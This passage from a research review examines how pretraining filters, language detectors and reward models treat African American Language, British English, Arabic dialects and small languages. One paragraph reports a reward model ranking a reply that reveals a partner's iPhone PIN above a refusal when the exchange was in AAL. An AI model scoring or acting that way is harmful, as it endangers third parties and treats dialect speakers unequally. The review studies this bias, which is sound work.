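Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters directly on two samples of documents from RedPajama-v2. The first contained all 235,490 documents that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAL. The second, meant to represent mainstream American English, contained an equal number drawn at random from those rated at least 80% likely to be White-aligned. The filters included a language detector, toxicity detectors, quality classifiers with various reference corpora, a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, and language models that grade pages.

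These filters produce different kinds of number, so Deas and colleagues put them on one scale:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is a document's score from one filter, and the mean and standard deviation are those of that filter's scores. They reversed the sign of perplexity so that a higher z always meant a document was more likely to stay in the corpus.

Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL sample a lower average score. A small gap in averages can matter when a filter is strict. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the averages are a tenth of a standard deviation apart. A filter that keeps the top 10% overall would then keep about 10.9% of the higher-scoring group and 9.2% of the lower. If it keeps only the top 2%, the figures are about 2.3% and 1.8%, a proportionally larger gap. These figures are illustrative, because the experiment compared average scores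 and applied no cut-off.

The count of 13 also includes some very small differences, and only nine of the 16 gaps were statistically significant. With samples this large, even a gap of a hundredth of a standard deviation should be significant, so if every filter scored the full samples, the other seven scored the two groups almost identically. The 16 tests are also not independent, because several of the filters were trained on the same reference text.

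Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that use Wikipedia as the example of good text. This is hard to explain on a simple typicality account, in which a filter penalises text unlike its reference corpus. Wikipedia is written in mainstream American English and other standard varieties, so its classifiers should have been among the harshest on AAL. One of the two was used to build the first RedPajama, yet RedPajama has the second-lowest share of AAL in the table. That corpus went through other processing too, but the contrast is a reason not to predict what a finished corpus will contain from a filter's average scores.

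The two samples had the same number of documents but were not matched for topic or length. The AAL documents averaged 510 units of text and the mainstream ones 785. Length can raise a classifier's score, as it did for the school newspapers, so part of the gap may be due to length rather than dialect.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) avoided this problem by using reasoning questions written in both varieties with the same meaning. Yang measured how uncertain nine language models were about the next token, averaged over each question. The models were more uncertain about the AAL version in 93% of pairs. This was also true when Yang made the models read one character at a time, so the way they split words into tokens can't be the whole cause. Average uncertainty usually rises with perplexity, although perplexity also depends on the token that actually comes next. A perplexity filter would therefore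 probably rank the AAL version lower, but Yang did not run one. Yang also tested reward models, with less consistent results.

### Speech, lyrics and tweets

In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues compared three kinds of AAL: 11,787 passages of transcribed conversation, 10,000 hip hop songs and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations above both other sources, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The average tweet was about 20 units long and the average song 441, so higher scores don't simply reflect greater length.

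Deas and colleagues had expected the conversations to score well because they contain fewer of the words typical of lyrics and social media. Much of what the filters penalise may therefore be slang, spelling and song format rather than AAL grammar. If so, ordinary speech in AAL would be less affected. But the experiment had no mainstream conversations, songs or tweets for comparison, so it can't rule out that a filter scores AAL conversations above AAL lyrics but below the same conversations in mainstream American English.

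### How often the detector is wrong

All the counts and the main filter experiment depend on a detector that was trained on tweets but applied to web pages. Deas and colleagues checked it with three native AAL speakers who have studied linguistics or computational linguistics. These annotators judged 1,054 texts from C4 that the detector had labelled as AAL, and agreed well on whether a text contained features of AAL.

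| Detector's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Texts in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector was wrong more often than it was right in every band, and it did worst where it was most confident. Deas and colleagues attribute this to the detector's reliance on individual words. A page of search keywords full of abbreviations, or a list of rappers, may contain many words common in AAL tweets but no sentences in AAL. The detector gave a probability of 0.80 to both a list of hip hop artists and a computer file that began with rows of hash signs.

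The annotators' figures average about 42% when weighted by the number of documents in each band. If that rate held for everything labelled AAL in C4, the true share would be closer to 0.03% than 0.07%. But the five bands cover only about 60,000 of the 280,604 labelled documents. The annotators checked none of the rest, in which AAL was the most likely of the four labels but had a probability below one half. They also didn't look for AAL in documents that the detector gave another label, so we don't know how much AAL the detector missed.

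The errors matter most for the filter experiment, which used only documents with a probability of 0.8 or more. In C4, a native speaker found no AAL in about 70% of such documents. The rate in RedPajama-v2 could be higher or lower. Nobody has annotated its documents, and the mix is evidently different, since it yielded 235,490 documents at that level and C4 only about a thousand. If the rate is similar, most of the "AAL" sample consisted of track listings, keyword pages and computer code, which many filters are designed to remove.

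This may also explain the Wikipedia exceptions. An encyclopedia has many pages about musicians and their albums, so a classifier trained on it could give high scores to a page full of artists' names, whatever its grammar. This is a guess, but checking a few hundred of the highest-scoring documents by hand would test it. For now, the 13-in-16 result is moderate evidence that filters give lower scores to text that resembles AAL in its vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about sentences that AAL speakers write than the comparison of matched questions is.

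### Quantity and authenticity

Even text that does contain AAL features may represent its speakers badly. In C4, Deas and colleagues' annotators thought 51% of such texts seemed unlikely to come from a native speaker. They thought 70% of these doubtful texts were not written by a human. The rest included forum posts with exaggerated dialect and company accounts using AAL to sell things, such as one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below." After the detector's errors are also excluded, roughly one in five of the labelled documents checked contains AAL and plausibly came from someone who speaks it. The annotators' impressions are fallible too. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, judges rated 21% of human-written AAL texts as unnatural or probably not human.

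Song lyrics make up another part of the total. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4, and 15% when the blocklist wasn't applied, shared a run of at least eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop songs. Deas and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because the collection is incomplete and websites spell lyrics differently. However, some matches could be ordinary phrases. Hip hop is part of Black culture, but a model that learned AAL mainly from lyrics would be poorly prepared for everyday questions in AAL, such as one about a tax form.

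A filter can reduce the amount of AAL in a corpus while making what remains more authentic, and the C4 blocklist seems to have done this. Without the list, the annotators judged 48.1% of the AAL texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 40.7% stereotyped or harmful. With the list, the figures fell to 28.9% and 24.5%. The list was meant to remove offensive text, and here it did, though it also removed much inoffensive text. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the annotators hardly agreed with one another on which texts were appropriate and not at all on which were stereotyped. Deas and colleagues had deliberately left both terms undefined to record the annotators' personal views.

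Authenticity matters less for some purposes than for others. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and others in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. Those users would still benefit from a model that understands AAL, which requires examples of how people really write and speak.

### Sources or filters

Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect AAL's share of a corpus more than the filters do. They note that most filters scored transcribed conversations above lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts exist online, so no change to a filter would bring many of them into a corpus built from web pages. They also found that only about 5% of the websites behind the AAL documents in C4 were on a list of popular sites, and most of those were entertainment sites.

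African American Language (AAL) stays close to 0.1% of C4 even without its blocklist, and makes up only about 0.2% to 0.4% of RedPajama-v2, which is hardly filtered. A developer who wants AAL to make up 1% of a corpus can't reach that share by relaxing filters on Common Crawl.

FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu have the same source, so the thirtyfold drop between them comes from FineWeb-Edu's stricter filter. Some of the drop is surely due to the loss of lyrics pages and keyword lists, which have little educational value in any dialect. One of the labelled texts that survived is an odd one, a description of folk medicine in old-fashioned dialect spelling, with "duh wite root" for "the white root". Sources limit how much AAL a web corpus can hold, and a strict filter can then remove most of that small amount. Both effects are large, and the evidence doesn't show that either is generally larger.

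### Other dialects

British English has plenty of prestige and published prose, but training corpora are still skewed toward American English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six training corpora and found the American form more common in all six. In C4, American spellings made up 75% of the total and American vocabulary 67%. These are counts of finished corpora, so they don't show what any filter removed. American spelling was slightly less dominant in Wikipedia, at 73%, than in C4 or RefinedWeb. A classifier that separates Wikipedia from ordinary web text might therefore give British spelling a small advantage, which is another case where closeness to the majority poorly predicts the score.

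Perplexity does seem to follow prestige, at least in Egyptian Arabic. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) took sentences in Sa'idi, a stigmatised dialect that is scarce online, and replaced dialect features with either their equivalents in the prestigious Cairo dialect or meaningless forms. Four of the five models gave the Cairo version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and the fifth did so about half the time. When the Cairo version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the meaningless one in about 90% of cases. The models could therefore distinguish the dialect from nonsense when the rest of the sentence stayed the same. This is harder for a filter, which compares whole pages on different subjects, because a difference in topic could easily affect perplexity more than a verb ending does.

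Some developers of Arabic corpora remove dialect on purpose. *AQL-Lite* (Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane, 2026) describes a pipeline that trains a classifier to recognise Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and deletes everything else, which cut the corpus from 325 billion tokens to 275 billion. An earlier rule requires at least 70% of the characters to be Arabic. Many people write Arabic dialects in Latin letters, a practice known as Arabizi, and a page written entirely that way fails the rule regardless of its quality. Neither step measures typicality in the sense of probability. *AQL-Lite* excludes dialect because it was designed for the standard variety, whereas C4's filtering removed AAL as a side effect.

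Developers who do want dialect face the same choice between quantity and authenticity. *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic models, added about 600 million tokens in 17 dialects, collected under close human supervision, but these make up only about 0.1% of its 624 billion Arabic tokens. Its successor, *Jais 3* (2026), warns that rules tuned on English web pages "silently discard" a lot of valid Arabic, and uses separate filters for each source. It also relies on far more artificial text. Translated or synthetic Arabizi makes up about 16% of its main additional training data, and a language model produced its parallel dialect text by translating English conversations. This supplies more dialect than the web can, but possibly not as people write it. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even leading models struggle to write natural-sounding English dialect.

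## What filtering gains, in English and in smaller languages

Filtering removes some dialect and personal essays, but developers use it because much of the raw web is poor training material and because models trained on filtered text do better on standard tests for the same amount of computation. In small languages, the unfiltered text can be almost unusable. These benefits are well documented, but those tests contain so little dialect or minority content that they could hardly show the effect of losing it.

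### Cleaner text and better scores

Penedo and colleagues measured the effect of each cleaning step behind their FineWeb collection by training models that differed only in their data. Common Crawl's ready-made text files contained so many menus and so much boilerplate that models clearly improved when the team extracted the text again from the original pages. A basic filter on web addresses, language and repetition improved the models further.

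One of their experiments helps explain why developers distrust unusual pages. They started with the newest of 96 web snapshots and worked backwards, deleting every page that closely matched one they had already kept. This left about a tenth of a snapshot from 2013, the pages with no close match in later snapshots. A model trained on these remaining pages did worse than one trained on the deleted pages, and the remaining pages contained more adverts, badly formatted text and incoherent lists of keywords.

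Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a contest to compare whole filters. Entrants choose training text from the same pool of web pages, train the same models in the same way and run the same 53 tests, so a difference in scores must come from the data. In their own trial runs, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained for longer on their final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, reached 64%, which was 6.6 points above the previous best model with open data, using 40% less computation. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in picking good training text.

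In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several filters by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 119 billion tokens from each of four English datasets: FineWeb, its educational subset FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, and the 10% of FineWeb that their own classifier scored highest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

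| Test | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | Messmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 58.8 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 30.1 | 38.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30.3 | 34.7 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 8.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 59.3 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 60.4 |
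| PIQA (handling physical objects) | 76.2 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |

All three filtered datasets had a better average rank than FineWeb, but none beat it on PIQA. FineWeb-Edu, which consists of pages suitable for a school, raised the score on easy science questions by 11 points but lowered the scores for everyday situations and physical objects by about 2. Filtering evidently makes a model better at some things and slightly worse at others, even within standard English.

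Gains are usually smaller when the starting text is already fairly clean. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports relative improvements of 1% to 5% from filtering The Pile, C4 and FineWeb, which had already had some cleaning, for models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters. *Gaperon* reports training four 1.5-billion-parameter models and getting the best results from FineWeb-Edu and the top tenth of its own web corpus, ahead of the same corpus without that filter.

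### What a quality classifier rewards

Nait Saada and colleagues found support for only part of the obvious explanation for these gains, which is that a classifier finds pages like its reference corpus and that such pages teach a model more. They trained models of 350 million parameters on web text selected with five reference sets, then measured the models' accuracy on ARC Easy and how well they predicted the reference text. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, although a reference set of mathematical pages gave worse results when the selection became very narrow. Prediction of the reference text usually improved at first but then got worse.

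The classifier formula explains how both can happen. It ranks documents by r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x), the ratio of their probabilities in the reference set and on the raw web. A filter keeps the pages for which r(x) is at least some cut-off τ. If Z is the share of the web that it keeps, the probability of a document in the filtered data is

p_kept(x) = p_web(x) / Z = p_ref(x) / ( Z · r(x) ) when r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

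Suppose that chatty answers to personal questions make up 10% of the reference set and also 10% of the web. The ratio of the two shares is 1, so a filter with a cut-off of 2 discards every such page, even though a tenth of its examples of good text are like that. In effect, the filter also screens the reference set and disregards the parts that resemble the ordinary web.

Nait Saada and colleagues saw this when they divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. As they made the filter stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. They consider this beneficial because text that resembles a noisy web is probably worse, and because the top parts were also closer to the benchmark questions. Much of the bottom tenth may well be poor, but the ordinary web also contains informal and dialect writing, which the ratio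 can't separate from the noise. A developer who adds a little dialect to the reference set, in proportion to its share of the web, may therefore not protect it at all.

Nait Saada and colleagues next asked whether the score measures quality in any deeper sense. They count one collection as higher quality than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. This can happen because training is imperfect and clean text can be easier to learn from. To check the criterion, they made collections in which a growing share of documents had their tokens shuffled. Models trained on less shuffled collections mostly did better even on the more shuffled ones. Collections ranked by classifier score did not show this pattern. Low-scoring pages are therefore not simply damaged versions of high-scoring pages, and a model learns things from them that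 it doesn't learn from high-scoring ones. This is why the researchers tie the score to similarity of style or subject.

The classifier is still useful. In another experiment, the researchers used it to select the top 20% of a web crawl, treated this selection as a new reference set, and filtered the crawl again to get the top 1%. A model trained on the second selection had an accuracy of 53.8%, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the new reference set, so more text like the reference was not the best training data. The current version of the paper, from June 2026, recommends using filters mainly to remove bad text at scale rather than to select a small "golden" subset. That use is safer for minority text because a looser cut-off keeps more of everything.

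*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) gives more direct evidence that style matters. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only its presentation. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on its scale of 0 to 5, and the rewriting had a larger effect on two similar classifiers. At the usual threshold of 3, the FineWeb-Edu classifier would accept about 6% of pages that it had rejected before the rewriting (the paper's abstract gives 7%). That is a large change for a filter that normally keeps less than a tenth of its input.

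Rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined. Some of the rise may be deserved, because a rewriter that drops menus and repairs muddled sentences makes a page more useful to a learner. They also had students grade 100 pages by the original criteria, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. They didn't test dialect, but an encyclopedic rewrite of a page in AAL would normally turn it into mainstream American English, so a preference for the encyclopedic version would probably work against the original.

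### How strict a filter should be

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) found that stricter filtering improved a language model only up to a point, though many developers then assumed that stricter filtering always gave better data. Gao copied GPT-3's selection rule and ran it at six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of web pages; GPT-3's developers had discarded 98.7%. He trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each setting. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell, and on almost every task the strictest filter was not the best.

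Gao suspected that the classifier was removing good text that differed from its reference, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. He measured how much of the surviving text resembled books or medical abstracts, neither of which is low-quality writing by any normal standard. The share that resembled books held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. The share that resembled medical abstracts dropped even earlier.

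His measurements also show that book-like text started to disappear before scores fell on LAMBADA, a test built from passages of novels. The scores began to fall only after the filter had discarded roughly another 20% of all pages. A developer who watched only the test scores would have noticed the loss late, even though this test was closely related to the missing text.

The point at which stricter filtering starts to hurt results depends on the classifier and on how much computation the developer uses in training. For Chinese, German and French, Messmer and colleagues got better results from keeping the top 10% of pages than from keeping 15% or 20%, at least with their best classifier. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that the best share to keep grows in proportion to C^0.25 on one pool of web text and C^0.14 on another, where C is training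 computation. Ten times as much computation would justify keeping about 1.8 or 1.4 times as much text.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found an extreme case of that trend, in which larger models did best with no filtering at all. It compared a 670-million-token sample of the raw web with five filtered versions of the same sample. Small models did better on filtered text. But with at least 330 million parameters and enough passes through the data, models predicted clean text best when trained on the raw sample. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order, probably because related words still appeared together.

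The same paper estimates that training on its entire 240-trillion-token pool would beat training on a rule-filtered version at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times its figure for the largest training runs. That estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Filtering helps for now, but if the trend holds, developers with growing budgets will have good reasons to loosen their filters, which would also let more minority text back in.

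### Benchmarks without minority text

Developers generally choose a filter by training small models on its output and comparing their benchmark scores. The benchmark therefore decides what counts as good text, and the connection is easiest to see in a method that uses no reference corpus. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, took 90 existing language models and looked for websites whose text the better models found easier to predict. For each website j they calculated

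γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) · ( rankⱼ(xₖ,ⱼ) − rankⱼ(xₗ,ⱼ) )

where the sum is over all pairs of different models k and l, yₖ is model k's error on the benchmark, and xₖ,ⱼ is its loss on the website's text, a measure that rises with perplexity. The rank compares that loss with the other models' losses on the same site. If three models come in the same order on benchmark error and on loss, γ is 8. If the two orders are opposite, it is −8. Thrush and colleagues took websites from the highest γ downwards until they had enough text, then trained a classifier to recognise similar pages.

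With models of 160 million parameters, this method matched the best classifier from *DataComp-LM* on eight benchmarks. In later preregistered tests with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, it outperformed that classifier on raw web text and did about equally well on text that was already heavily filtered.

The procedure has no built-in preference for Wikipedia or any other style, so whether it selects AAL pages depends on the benchmark. Strong models tend to predict almost all text better than weak ones, so an AAL page is selected only if how well models predict it tracks their benchmark scores more closely than it does for other pages. This might happen if the benchmark has many questions in AAL, but there is no particular reason to expect it if the benchmark is entirely in mainstream English.

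Other filters depend on the benchmark less directly. Suppose AAL makes up 0.1% of a corpus and a filter removes all of it. Scores on a benchmark with no AAL would not fall, and might rise slightly because other text had replaced the AAL, so the developer would keep the filter. Some classifiers are tied more closely to benchmarks because they use test questions as examples of good text. Messmer and colleagues included MMLU among their examples and then reported scores on MMLU. To check whether the filter had simply collected pages containing the answers, they deleted every page that shared a run of 13 words with a test. The English MMLU score was then 32.2%, compared with 30.5% for FineWeb with the same deletions. Their model had evidently learned something more general than the answers, though still something that raises MMLU scores.

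How developers choose benchmarks adds to the problem. For *FineWeb2*, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) examined 197 tests in nine languages and kept 84. They wanted tests on which small models soon beat chance, improve steadily, score with little noise and rank in a consistent order. These requirements are sensible for comparing datasets with little compute, but a test of an ability that depends on scarce text would probably fail them, because a small model would score near chance for a long time. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't measure bias or diversity.

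None of this shows that filtered models serve dialect speakers worse. A model that reasons better may also understand questions in AAL better, even if it has read less AAL. But when Penedo and colleagues measured how well models predicted AAL tweets, the model trained on educationally filtered data did worse. Testing comprehension and helpfulness in AAL, on models that differ only in their filter, would answer the question better than more MMLU scores.

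### Languages with little text

For many smaller languages, the main danger is that a corpus meant for the language contains hardly any of it. Suppose that a language has 1,000 pages on the web, a close relative has 10 million, and the language detector wrongly assigns 0.1% of the relative's pages to the smaller language. The smaller language's corpus then gets 10,000 wrong pages, ten times the number of right ones. In practice, Penedo and colleagues found that false matches sometimes made up more than 90% of the data for such languages. Filtering is then the only way to get a usable corpus.

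*FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and its developers set the cut-offs separately for each. Earlier datasets kept pages on which the language detector's confidence was above a fixed score, such as 0.7 in the multilingual corpus mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. This treats languages unequally, because a detector is less confident about a language with close relatives. The *FineWeb2* rule is

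threshold = max( 0.3, min( 0.9, median − standard deviation ) )

where the median and standard deviation are those of the scores for pages in that language. If the median is 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.10, the threshold is 0.85. If they are 0.50 and 0.25, the formula gives 0.25 and the lower limit raises it to 0.3. In training experiments, Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8 and Swahili with about 0.3. Even that low setting removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 would have removed still more.

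The rules on word length, punctuation and similar features also have different cut-offs in each language. For one group of rules, the cut-off is the value that would remove 10% of the language's Wikipedia. For another, it is the value that would remove the same share of pages as the English rule removes in English. Where a language has no Wikipedia, the text used to train the language detector takes its place. These rules don't measure probability, but what counts as normal still depends on a reference corpus.

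A poor Wikipedia can therefore distort the filter. The pipeline requires each page to contain at least two of the language's most common words, and Penedo and colleagues compiled the word lists automatically from the reference texts. Some Wikipedias contained so much English that many of the listed words were English, and the researchers had to correct the lists.

For roughly a third of the languages, more than 10% of the pages looked like false matches. For these languages, Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in the language but rare in all others, and removed pages that contained none of them. This filter works in the opposite way to a typicality score, because it keeps pages in a small language for being unlike those in large ones. It suits a language with a distinctive vocabulary, but pidgins and creoles take much of theirs from a larger language. The lists proved too short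 and strict for English-based pidgins, so the team also kept pages whose web address contained the language's name, its code or a related country domain. A page in Nigerian Pidgin on a general blogging site could still fail both tests. When speakers checked three smaller languages by hand, the share of correct pages had risen by almost 30% for some of them, but nobody counted how many genuine pages the filter had removed.

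Filtering has clear benefits in the languages where researchers have measured them. Models trained on *FineWeb2* beat those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, though in some languages a dataset built by specialists in that language did better still. The 14 languages include Swahili and Telugu but no creole or regional dialect. Most of the other languages in *FineWeb2* have too little text to train a model on, since only 203 of its 1,868 language-script combinations have 10,000 documents or more.

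In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because little else is online and partly because the only clean text for training a detector is often the Bible. A detector trained on scripture may well fail to recognise a football forum in the same language. So even a correctly filtered corpus can teach a model the language of translated scripture but very little about how people talk.

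### Quality classifiers beyond English

*FineWeb2* relies mainly on rules, and developers have since added quality classifiers. Messmer and colleagues trained one for each of 20 languages, using exam questions, instructions with answers, and conversations with assistants as examples of good text. In Chinese, German and French, models trained on the top 10% of pages matched the unfiltered model's MMLU score with as little as 15% of the training text. For Arabic and Danish, a stricter cut would have left too few tokens, so they kept 56% and 65% of the pages, and the gains were smaller.

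They stopped at 20 languages because the supply of documents falls quickly after that. A filter also needs good examples to learn from. When they used only a small set of regional exam questions as the reference, models did worse on average than with no classifier. Most of the German questions in that set came from driving-licence exams. A narrow reference corpus can thus make a filter harmful even on ordinary benchmarks. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that many languages lack enough good native text to train their own classifier.

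One way around this is to adapt an English classifier. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* describes translating about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, scoring the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and training a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. For 1-billion-parameter models, the average benchmark score rose from 38.5% without a classifier to about 41%. For 8-billion-parameter models, it rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, but the filter affected only the last 63 billion tokens of their much longer training run.

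The results offer some evidence that borrowing English standards does not reduce a model's local knowledge. Scores on INCLUDE, a collection of regional exam questions, were slightly higher with the adapted classifiers than with no classifier at both model sizes. On CulturalBench, which covers customs in different countries, overall scores were 61.6% with the adapted educational classifier, 61.4% with a classifier trained on native examples, and 59.3% with a version trained only on English pages.

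The country results are too noisy to interpret. The French score fell from 64.3% to 57.1%, which is the drop that one extra mistake in 14 questions would produce. The CulturalBench comparison also includes no model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text, so it can't isolate any loss caused by filtering. The developers conclude only that the adaptation adds no bias if the original English classifier has none. An English filter's preferences for certain topics and styles would presumably carry over to the adapted version.

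The translation step could help dialects. A Moroccan Arabic page and its equivalent in Modern Standard Arabic should have similar English translations, and so similar scores, whereas a classifier trained on formal Arabic would easily tell them apart. This depends on the translator understanding the dialect and on the new classifier recognising it, and nobody has tested either with matched pages. The new classifier also gave lower scores to languages missing from its training data. Developers can avoid penalising those languages by keeping a fixed share of pages in each one, as this team did, instead of applying one score cut-off to all.

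### Undisclosed filters

All these results come from open datasets, while the filters behind leading commercial models are mostly secret. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies often treat their methods of choosing training text as "closely guarded trade secrets", and Li and colleagues noted that even Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose parameters anyone can download, came with only a coarse description of their data. GPT-3's developers described their classifier, and Llama 3's developers also used one. But descriptions like this leave out most of what matters here, such as the full reference text, the cut-offs for each language and the share of each dialect or language that the filter removed.

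Outsiders can measure how well a downloadable model predicts text in a dialect, as Thrush and colleagues did for thousands of websites. A poor result could come from the sources, the filter or later training, and only the developer has the discarded pages needed to identify the cause.

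## Reward models given the same content in two dialects

Filters affect how much African American Language (AAL) is in a model's pretraining data. Reward models could disadvantage AAL speakers later, in preference training, if they rank answers in AAL less accurately or score an answer lower because it is in AAL. Several experiments have looked for these effects by giving reward models the same content in two dialects. Dialect often changes the score, but AAL does not always score lower.

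### Rule-made and human-written AAL

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 openly available reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher. After removing items that contained code, the researchers converted the remaining 1,843 from mainstream American English to African American Language (AAL), using ten rules for grammar, such as dropping "is", and ten for spelling words the way AAL speakers pronounce them.

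All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL versions. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one item, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored a refusal above the reply "1234" when the exchange was in mainstream English, but scored "1234" above the refusal when it was in AAL. An assistant trained on such scores could become less safe or less helpful for people who write in AAL.

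Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models score a text lower in AAL than in mainstream English. They reused the benchmark items and added 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them tweets in AAL that people had rewritten in mainstream English. The table gives d, the average score gap between the two versions, in standard deviations. Positive values mean the mainstream version scored higher. In the last two rows, only the dialect of the answer changes.

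| Texts compared | Range of d | Models favouring mainstream English | Models favouring AAL | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark items and their rule-made AAL versions | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written pairs, no prompt | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Two answers to a mainstream prompt, AAL rule-made | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Two answers to an AAL prompt, AAL rule-made | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

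The results in the first two rows conflict. Every reward model preferred mainstream English to AAL generated by rules, most of them strongly, but more than half preferred AAL when people had written both versions.

Unnatural rewrites probably explain part of the conflict. In earlier studies, AAL speakers judged each grammar rule to be at least 91% accurate. They rated posts altered by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Those ratings were for social-media posts, and the rules may work less well on an assistant's long, formal answers. In the examples Mire and colleagues print, "lift each other up" became "lift eat otha up" and "types of financial crimes" became "tops of financial crimes". These look like typing errors, and a reader who speaks AAL might mark them down too. Mire and colleagues compared the rewrites only with clean mainstream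 text. A third version, in mainstream English with as many misspellings, would have shown how much of the penalty was for bad spelling.

The human-written pairs are more natural, but they have no prompts, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty. Reward models learn to score answers to requests, so it's unclear what a score means for a tweet that doesn't answer one. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the benchmark results.

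The results may also depend on which dialect the text was converted from. The benchmark items started in mainstream English and the tweets started in AAL, so a reward model that scores original text higher than converted text, whatever the dialect, would produce both of the first two rows. This could explain the nine models that scored a different dialect higher in each test, but not the six that scored mainstream English higher both times.

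The majority for AAL on the human-written pairs also depends on the type of model. Five of the 17 are assistants trained by direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. Their score for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x,y) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the model after preference training and π_ref is the model before it. An answer that is improbable under both models loses nothing, so a rare dialect gets a lower score only if preference training made it rarer still. Four of these five models favoured AAL, including the three with the largest effects. The other 12 models, which output a score directly, were evenly split, with five favouring each variety and two showing no significant difference.

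The human-written results therefore undermine the claim that reward models generally penalise AAL, though they don't show that the models generally favour it. Mire and colleagues also correlated each human-written text's score with how strongly the tweet-trained dialect detector associated the text with AAL. In nine of the 17 models, the more AAL-like texts tended to score lower. But this test compares texts on different subjects, so the result is hard to interpret and is weaker evidence than the pairs.

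### Replies to prompts in AAL

The reward models preferred the mainstream answer whether the prompt was mainstream or AAL (last two rows of the table). On average, d was 0.62 after a mainstream prompt and 0.57 after an AAL one, so the user's dialect made very little difference. People often adjust their speech towards the person they are talking to, and reward models that encouraged this would have preferred AAL answers when the prompt was in AAL.

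Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. That may be true, but the AAL answers came from the same rules as before, and a reward model that gives garbled spelling lower scores would produce the same result. The comparison does show that an AAL prompt offsets almost none of the penalty, whatever causes it.

Too little AAL in the training data may be one reason for the lower accuracy. The detector gave texts in the public preference datasets used to train these models an average AAL probability of only 5% to 8%, compared with 39% for the human-written AAL texts. The detector is unreliable on individual documents, but a gap this wide probably means that AAL really is scarce in those datasets.

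### The same answer to two versions of a question

Yang tested ten newer reward models in a way that avoids both the odd rewrites and the empty prompt. The questions came from ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems that AAL speakers had rewritten in AAL. Yang paired each version of a question with the same correct answer and calculated

Δr = r(mainstream question, answer) − r(AAL question, answer)

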